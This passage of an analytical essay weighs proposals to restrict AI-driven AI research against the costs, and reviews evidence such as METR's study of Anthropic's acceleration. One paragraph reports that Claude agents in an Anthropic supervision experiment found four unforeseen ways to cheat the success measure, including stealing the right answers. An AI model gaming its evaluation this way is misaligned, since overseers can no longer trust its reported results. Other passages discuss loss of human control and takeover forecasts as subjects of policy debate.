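The post also objects that OpenAI never precisely defines a generational improvement and judges for itself whether a model has achieved one. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety tests, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. The post proposes instead that companies halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This would end self-assessment, but time horizons that long can't yet be measured reliably. METR warned in May that its results were unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours.

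OpenAI can also change its commitments. It had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but when it revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A company that fears falling behind has an obvious reason to want this exception, but the exception would apply during a race, when the threshold would be most useful.

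### Proposals to measure first

Some researchers would first measure how much of AI research is automated. Sarma and colleagues report that AI writes most new code at several leading laboratories, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They found no systematic reporting on how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Without these figures, a regulator could hardly tell whether a company had moved from assisted to autonomous research.

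CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on signs of progress in automating AI research. Most of what the public knows about this progress therefore comes from what companies choose to release.

The think tank IFP published 23 policy ideas on automated AI research in August 2026. It wants Congress to require more transparency and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year. IFP also wants better technology for verifying agreements and preparation for possible international cooperation, according to *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). These steps would restrict little by themselves, but they could make a later restriction enforceable.

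IFP also wants to extend America's lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks. MIRI's agreement would give up that lead. IFP's approach makes sense if the country would use the extra time to be careful, but a longer lead would add little safety if domestic competition kept the pace up anyway.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is at an earlier stage. The institute plans to work with developers and government safety bodies on thresholds, monitoring and ways to escalate a warning. It says there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

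### The calls to slow down in 2026

People inside the AI companies also called for ways to slow the work. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company wanted a global coordination mechanism, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements, in which the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The proposal covered AI development as a whole, and Anthropic did not announce a pause of its own.

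Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. The announcement came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. The timing is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's motives, but the proposal might still be good. Giansiracusa's doubt that rivals would cooperate is a more serious objection, because Anthropic's offer depends on their cooperation.

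In July, employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement more specifically about automated research. Clark reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, did not specify a speed limit or a date for a pause.

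Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Outside evaluators could at least see how a company uses its own models, but that access alone would not let them stop it.

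OpenAI has a reason not to give up on automated research altogether. It said in September that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", but that an automated AI researcher could also research safety. Scher and colleagues think automating safety research might work if companies became far more cautious, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. A rule could try to allow only safety research, but that research often needs the same experiments and code as other AI research.

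Willison (2026) quotes a simpler proposal on his blog. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. This would leave ordinary coding unrestricted and keep one company from pulling far ahead. The frontier could still advance, although the proposer claims that it would stop by definition. A rival could use the top model to build a better one and take first place, and the next rival could then do the same.

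## The case against restricting AI coding

Jeremy Howard, the machine-learning researcher behind that last proposal, does not want AI research to slow down. Many others oppose restrictions on using AI to build AI, for different reasons. Some think recursive self-improvement is much less dangerous than its critics fear. Others accept that AI is speeding up AI research and that this is risky, but expect a restriction to do more harm than good.

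These opponents of restrictions agree on little besides policy. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who gave a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, writes in a heading of *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that he is "not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". Jeff Clune, a co-founder of the company Recursive Superintelligence, is trying to build self-improving AI, although he has lost sleep over it on many nights and calls the risks tremendous in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

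### Doubts about the danger

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". In their view, a new capability changes the world only as fast as people learn new skills and change how they work. In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan illustrated this lag with OpenAI's admission that few ChatGPT users had been using its more advanced models each day. He did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

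This is a good reason to doubt that a much better model would transform hospitals or courts within a year, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI companies could speed up their own research. They are the first users of their own models and don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, another sceptical essay, distinguishes the pace at which models improve from the pace at which the economy changes, and places many of the stubborn barriers in the economy. Narayanan also qualified his framework, calling it correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". People who fear an intelligence explosion think it would be such a discontinuity, so we can't use the framework to predict whether one is coming.

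Other doubters argue that coding does not determine how fast research moves inside the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which an AI may not be able to do for some time, however well it programs. But predictions about which tasks will hold AI up have a poor record. The same article notes that designing new algorithms seemed a fairly safe job until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

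Data may be a more lasting limit, because even an AI that wrote perfect training code would need data to train on. In mathematics and programming, an AI can generate problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and use them to train the next model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this may not work in other fields, where checking an answer can require human experts or real-world experience. Current models also need far more examples than people do.

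AI can partly loosen this limit. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how companies now hire specialists to build practice environments for models. An expert in cross-border company takeovers, for instance, might design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Agents could speed up parts of this work, including the interviews with the expert, but they would still depend on someone who knows what a good takeover looks like.

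Doubters also point out that AI has helped to build AI for years without a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam sorts self-improvement into five types, from tools that make researchers more productive (Type 1), through growing autonomy with diminishing returns (Types 2 to 4), to a runaway loop (Type 5). He sees real progress on the first two, since AI helps engineers and large models help train smaller ones. He found no clear evidence of Type 3, although Alibaba had recently made strong claims, and certainly none of Type 4. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement eventually but doubts that it would run away, because he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself.

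The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of a "bait and switch" when it warned about recursive self-improvement in June 2026. In his view, the company had shown only that coding was faster, with people still directing it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* adds that Anthropic had not separated the gains from the self-improvement loop from those from more compute, more data and human research.

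METR's November study filled part of this gap. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of these figures because Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers, but they are not evidence that there was no speed-up. Invertedpassion raises much the same concerns and still concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement has begun. The study is easier to reconcile with Marcus's point about human direction than with any claim that AI coding makes no difference.

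The doubters have a strong case against banning AI coding altogether. If programming isn't the main limit on AI progress, a ban would give up a great deal of useful work for a small delay. Their case is much weaker against a rule that forbids only fully autonomous research, because if nobody does such research yet, the rule would block almost nothing today. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, was unsure whether an explosion would happen or how much it would matter in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one.

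### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that AI research is being automated. He works at OpenAI, which would lose business under some of the restrictions he criticises, though he says he writes only for himself. In February 2026 he predicted in the newsletter that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI, and that this would justify some targeted policy. In November, a week after METR's study appeared, he explained why he still opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI.

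His argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is important for making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to produce more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this the normal way for technology to develop. He calls it weak only by comparison, since this kind of compounding growth has been one of the most powerful forces in human history.

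In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball knows of no case in which this has happened. He argues that even people don't do it, because each generation leaves the next more knowledge to build on but doesn't design better brains for its children.

Ball thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical oversight, and he supports laws and norms worldwide to prevent this. He insists that people keep control in fact as well as in name, a position close to that of the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing.

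Ball objects to policies that treat every use of AI in AI development as suspect. He compares this with the climate movement, which he thinks began with concern about carbon emissions and drifted into hostility towards energy use and growth in general, although energy use goes together with wealth and health. He fears that worry about runaway AI will similarly lead policymakers to stigmatise an old and useful practice, block progress in fields such as biomedicine, and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security.

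Ball reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that the specifying was usually done by human researchers, working towards goals set by human managers. METR was confident that more computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. But research agents need computing power too, and Ball points out that the companies have enormously increased the amount they use to run models. If so, the speed of the loop is limited by how much computing power somebody is willing to pay for.

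He still sees risks in weak recursion, which he thinks could bring a faster rise in capability over the next year or so than any before, with greater dangers in chemistry, biology and cryptography. He would require the largest companies to have outside evaluators inside their development teams, disclose worrying incidents even when nobody was harmed, keep their systems secure, and undergo audits of their safety practices.

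The analogy with iron is weak in one respect, because a better model can take over some of the thinking as well as the labour, while better iron never helped a smith decide what to make next. Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement by whether the improver itself becomes more intelligent, whereas Ball distinguishes them by who is in charge. A loop could be weak by Ball's test and still produce, with each round, a system more able to run the next round alone.

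Companies may also have a reason to give up control. Ball himself described the pressure in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard. He imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate and allocate capital better than people can, so that human involvement only slows it down. Its managers would have a powerful incentive to stop intervening. Ball was talking about the whole economy, but a laboratory racing its rivals seems an especially clear example. People there might keep approving new models long after they had stopped understanding the choices behind them. A law against strong recursion would therefore need some way to distinguish real human control from formal approval.

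Supporters of restriction also think there may be too little time to wait for clear signs of strong recursion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and knows of no plan that would make it likely to go well. *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, concludes that regulators need the power to act before greater autonomy becomes irreversible.

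That seems right about creating the powers, which takes a long time, but it doesn't follow that governments should use all of them now. Mowshowitz himself warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027. A restriction so costly that countries abandon it after two years would be such a plan.

### What a restriction would cost

The most obvious drawback of restricting AI coding is lost productivity. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, and that staff in a survey typically estimated they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks both figures probably overstate the gain. A ban on coding ability would deprive every business that employs programmers of whatever part of the gain is real. This is the main reason most supporters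 of restriction would now limit only AI research.

Slower AI research would still delay the benefits of better models for everyone else. Ball argues that each dangerous capability is also useful. Skill at designing chemicals can yield new materials, and skill in synthetic biology is essential to the medical advances he hopes for. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns of a greater risk of losing control, says that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare. Supporters of a halt can reply that people would keep their current models and only wait longer for new ones. That answer is fair for most purposes, but less comforting to someone with a disease that a later model might have helped to cure.

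Software defence is a more immediate worry. Frontier AI systems had found critical weaknesses in core internet infrastructure, and Ball's lecture took place during the series of disclosures that followed, which some people called "Black October". The disclosures were meant to get the weaknesses repaired before attackers could use them. Ball adds that the weaknesses existed anyway, and that hostile states may already have known about some of them.

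Under a restriction on AI research, people could still search for bugs with existing models, but the restriction would hold back stronger models that might find more of them. How much this would hurt defenders depends mainly on which countries join. If every country with advanced AI took part, attackers would be held back too, but if one country stopped alone, attackers elsewhere might end up with better tools than its defenders.

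Opponents often extend this point about rivals to AI as a whole, arguing that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will reach the same capabilities first. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objects that this reasoning could justify practically anything, according to Dagens PS's *Nu förbättrar AI sig själv*, a Swedish summary of her column. But she also acknowledges that a pause would be hard. Genetic engineering researchers did pause in the 1970s, but their field was easier to delimit. Self-improving AI involves many methods, already in use at dozens of companies in several countries, and no single law or country could stop them all.

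Restricting AI coding would slow safety research, and this drawback should trouble supporters of restriction most. Ball points out that every leading AI company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI to monitor other agents, strengthen security and study how models work. An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives some idea of how much AI could help. Nine Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work, they reached 97% on the measure of success, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about a week.

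The agents also found four ways to cheat on the measure, none of which the researchers had foreseen. The most sophisticated amounted to stealing the right answers. Anthropic maintained that the cheating did not invalidate the main result, but concluded that people must still check both the results and the methods. That checking is the slow part, so the gain for safety research may be much smaller than the scores suggest.

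Another reply is that safety research must stay ahead of capability, and speeding up both equally doesn't help it do so. Suppose a safety problem would take four years to solve, and the models that make it urgent are also four years away. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the solution and the models both arrive in two years. The researchers are no better off, and legislators, whose work has not become faster, have two fewer years to act. Scientific American quotes Anthropic making a similar case for an option to slow down, so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. Ball could answer that a rule might slow safety research more than capability research. This is a real danger, since work on understanding models often improves them too, and a broad ban would cover it.

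### Who would keep the best models

Howard's objection is more about power than the speed of AI progress. Howard (2026) proposed that, if companies want a slowdown as they claim, the leader should bar only itself from using its best model for frontier research. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its top model for this research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. Under that approach, the frontier would keep moving and the gap between the leader and everyone else would widen.

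Howard wouldn't mind if rivals used the shared model to advance the frontier. He wants to "democratize" recursive self-improvement "as much as possible". His proposal is mainly a test of a company's sincerity, and it is a useful test because a company that restricts only its customers gives up nothing and gains a lead it can use to get further ahead.

The software engineer Ian Duncan fears that the law could make such a lead permanent. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), he worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-powered hacking and a handful of companies using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. The Hindustan Times article makes a milder version of the point, suggesting that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it finds Anthropic's leaders sincere.

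How strongly this counts against a restriction depends on whom the restriction binds. MIRI's proposed agreement would forbid the largest training runs, which only the richest developers can afford, so it would affect the leading developers first. Duncan's complaint would apply much more to expensive licences or rules written by the leading companies. Leaving self-improvement unrestricted may also concentrate power. If self-improvement depends on computing power, as Ball suggests, the company with the most chips benefits most, and access to a rival's model doesn't give a small laboratory more chips.

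*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* rejects the usual meaning of "democratizing" AI, which is making it cheaper or consulting its users. Anthropic, for example, once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles its model should follow. The paper argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. Howard's open access would let many more people take part in building it, but people who don't want it built would still have no say. Open access would also be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. Howard could fairly reply that a lead gained through a restriction might be just as hard to undo.

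## How much AI coding tools have sped up AI research

The arguments for and against restricting code generation both depend on how much AI now speeds up AI research. Nearly all the evidence so far is about people using AI as an assistant. The evidence ranges from trials with individual programmers to a study of how fast Anthropic's models improve.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose coding takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and AI makes it *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The project then needs (1 − f) + f/s of its original time, so it becomes faster by a factor of

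1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding becomes ten times faster, a project that is 30% coding speeds up by a factor of about 1.4 and one that is 80% coding by about 3.6, compared with 1.8 for the earlier example of a project that was half coding. The share of the project that is coding matters more than how fast the coding gets, because at 30% even instant coding would only raise the factor from 1.37 to 1.43.

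Each further speed-up in coding also helps the project less. In the project that was half coding, making coding ten times faster reduces it to 9% of the new total time. Making coding ten times faster again would speed up the whole project by only 9%.

But the formula assumes that people keep doing the same project. When code takes less time to write, they may write more of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher described this effect to METR. The researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, but that people try many more with AI.

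A different formula allows for this. Suppose researchers keep spending the share *f* of their time on coding but get *s* times as much code for it, and suppose extra experiments can partly replace judgement. A team that can't tell which of ten designs is best could then simply build all ten. Under a standard assumption in economics, called a Cobb–Douglas production function, output grows by a factor of sᶠ. The table compares the two formulas:

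| Share of work that is coding | Same project, coding 10 times faster | Same project, coding instant | Same hours, 10 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The last column is probably too high for AI research, because running ten times as many experiments also takes more chips. Neither formula subtracts the time people spend checking AI's code or lose when a bug spoils an experiment unnoticed. So the formulas are most useful for checking whether claims are consistent with each other, and the actual values of *f* and *s* have to be measured.

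### Trials with individual programmers

In 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools, with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster.

The data come from February to June 2025, and today's agents can do far longer tasks than the models those developers used, so the result is out of date for current tools. The developers' misjudgment still seems relevant, because they were experienced and had just finished the work, yet were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hindered them.

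METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable answer from it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. And some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

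Refusals to work without AI probably made the measured speed-up too small, because the developers who benefit most from AI lose the most without it. METR's February progress report (2026) added that some participants kept part of their work out of the study, which would have a similar effect. METR still concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but it couldn't determine by how much.

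The refusals are some evidence that the tools work, but the developers in the first trial also thought that AI was helping them. A better trial would need participants who are willing to work without AI but otherwise resemble those who aren't. They will become harder to find as more programmers forget how to work without it.

### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

The AI companies' best-known figures measure how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google put its share of AI-written code at 75% in April 2026.

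The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much time it saves. Suppose AI writes 80% of a team's code. If the team produces the same amount of code as before, people type only a fifth as much, but they may save little time because they now have to specify, read and correct the rest. If people type as much as before, the team now produces five times as much code, but some of the extra code may be scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

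Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, and the timing of the increase suggests that AI caused it. Anthropic reports that output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked independently for longer. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

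Thomas Kwa of METR found that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, every standard economic model he considered implies that the eightfold increase from coding agents alone has more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). The formula sᶠ shows roughly why, since eight times as much code would raise output by a factor of 2.8 if coding is half the work and 2 if it is a third.

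The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold, and the estimate falls from 2.8 to 2. Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the company's progress, which also depends on the chips available for experiments.

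### Researchers' estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic has also asked its researchers how much AI helps them. In February 2026 the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and for Mythos Preview the average answer was four times. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that this increase would amount to growth of about 16 times a year. He takes the increase seriously but doubts the absolute numbers, because programmers in METR's trial greatly overestimated their own gains.

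Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI sped up the work of Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. These are low-confidence guesses, but the post claims that well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of such surveys in May, when it reviewed the research-automation section of the company's February risk report. It thought the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

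That month METR (2026) published its own survey, in which participants typically said that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense because people with a fast assistant will take on small jobs that weren't worth doing before. Value is the better measure of the pace of AI research, since a laboratory gains little from finishing unimportant work quickly.

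The participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down during a period that included March 2025. The programmers in the trial did different work from the participants, so the results don't contradict each other, but the trial is a reason to discount the estimates somewhat. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind.

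### METR's study of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve rather than how productive people feel. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is the most thorough outside study so far of how AI affects AI research, though the public can see only part of its evidence.

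METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied its models free for the work. Critics are right that the study was not wholly independent, because Anthropic invited it, but METR had no fee to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

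Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the estimate.

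Part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, and that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index could hardly support METR's conclusion by itself.

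METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case the company's real acceleration was smaller than it appears. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing them with rivals' models undervalues them.

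METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Anyone who follows only product launches would therefore see a weaker trend, and see it later.

Some readers suspected that the graph showed a single jump instead of a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw it in several ways. A jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. The distinction matters because a company could get a one-off jump by training a bigger model, without any lasting change in how fast it works. But this alternative still has a substantial acceleration, well within METR's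 range, and dprkay accepts that METR had ruled out a jump alone.

The overall result was higher than several specialists had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Why staff reported a twelvefold gain

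Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers than METR. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR gave these polls very little weight. People had voted with emoji reactions, presumably without much thought. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's point that one person's improvement doesn't mean the whole company speeds up. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

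The two numbers could nevertheless both be roughly right. By the speed-up formula, if 55% of what limits progress became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, overall progress would double. This would fit a laboratory where people work much faster but still wait for training runs and for decisions about what to try next. It doesn't make the polls any more reliable, but it does mean that the polls and METR's estimate can't be used to refute each other.

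### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

The faster pace might have causes unrelated to AI assistance. METR is confident that it can rule out faster growth in training compute, but Ball pointed out that the companies also use far more compute to run their models.

METR roughly estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress as of October 2026. If the pace doubled, the simplest reading is that AI added 0.8 times the old pace and other factors added 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI alone sped it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives about 1.2 for the low end and 2.1 for the high end. The often-quoted doubling is therefore a little higher than the effect of AI itself, even by METR's estimates.

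Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher there told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a specific alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, companies began training reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in AI capabilities around the same time. nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate doubled too, but only in late 2025.

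If coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, we would expect OpenAI, which also uses them heavily, to have sped up again. Instead, each company appears to have sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough. So nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

This seems to be the best objection to METR's explanation, because it attributes the change to a cause already known to produce changes of that size. It also fits METR's own concern that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually low. OpenAI's faster pace lasted, so the effect of reasoning training need not have worn off by now.

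METR can answer that its estimate of AI's contribution is for October 2026, not for when the trend changed, and that it drew on evidence other than the index. Much of that evidence is hidden, so outsiders can't easily judge between the two explanations yet. They should be able to later, because a change in training methods would probably leave Anthropic at a new but steady pace, whereas AI assistance should keep increasing the pace as the assistants improve. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

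It is also unclear how far the gains extend beyond tasks that a computer or a clear rubric can score. The index focuses on such tasks, which METR lists as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also had some evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Data from real work give the sceptics some support. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would predict. His findings don't directly contradict METR's, because he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI. But they make it risky to assume that a model whose benchmark scores rise twice as fast also becomes useful for research twice as fast.

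### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

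Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

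McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable if the missing pages explain which techniques produced the speed-up, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold them from a government body that could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let someone outside the company check METR's reasoning without showing rivals how to reproduce the speed-up.

He also thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Publishing it might therefore not settle the matter either way.

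### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

The exact size of the speed-up has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra describes the version that took effect in July 2026 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

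In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic still considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

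METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may have crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling and estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, the company had warned investors in its amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

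She may be right, but METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities. The baselines also differ. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code by the end of that period, so the acceleration since before AI helped could be larger. But if Anthropic's progress during that period was unusually slow, the acceleration would be smaller against a fairer baseline.

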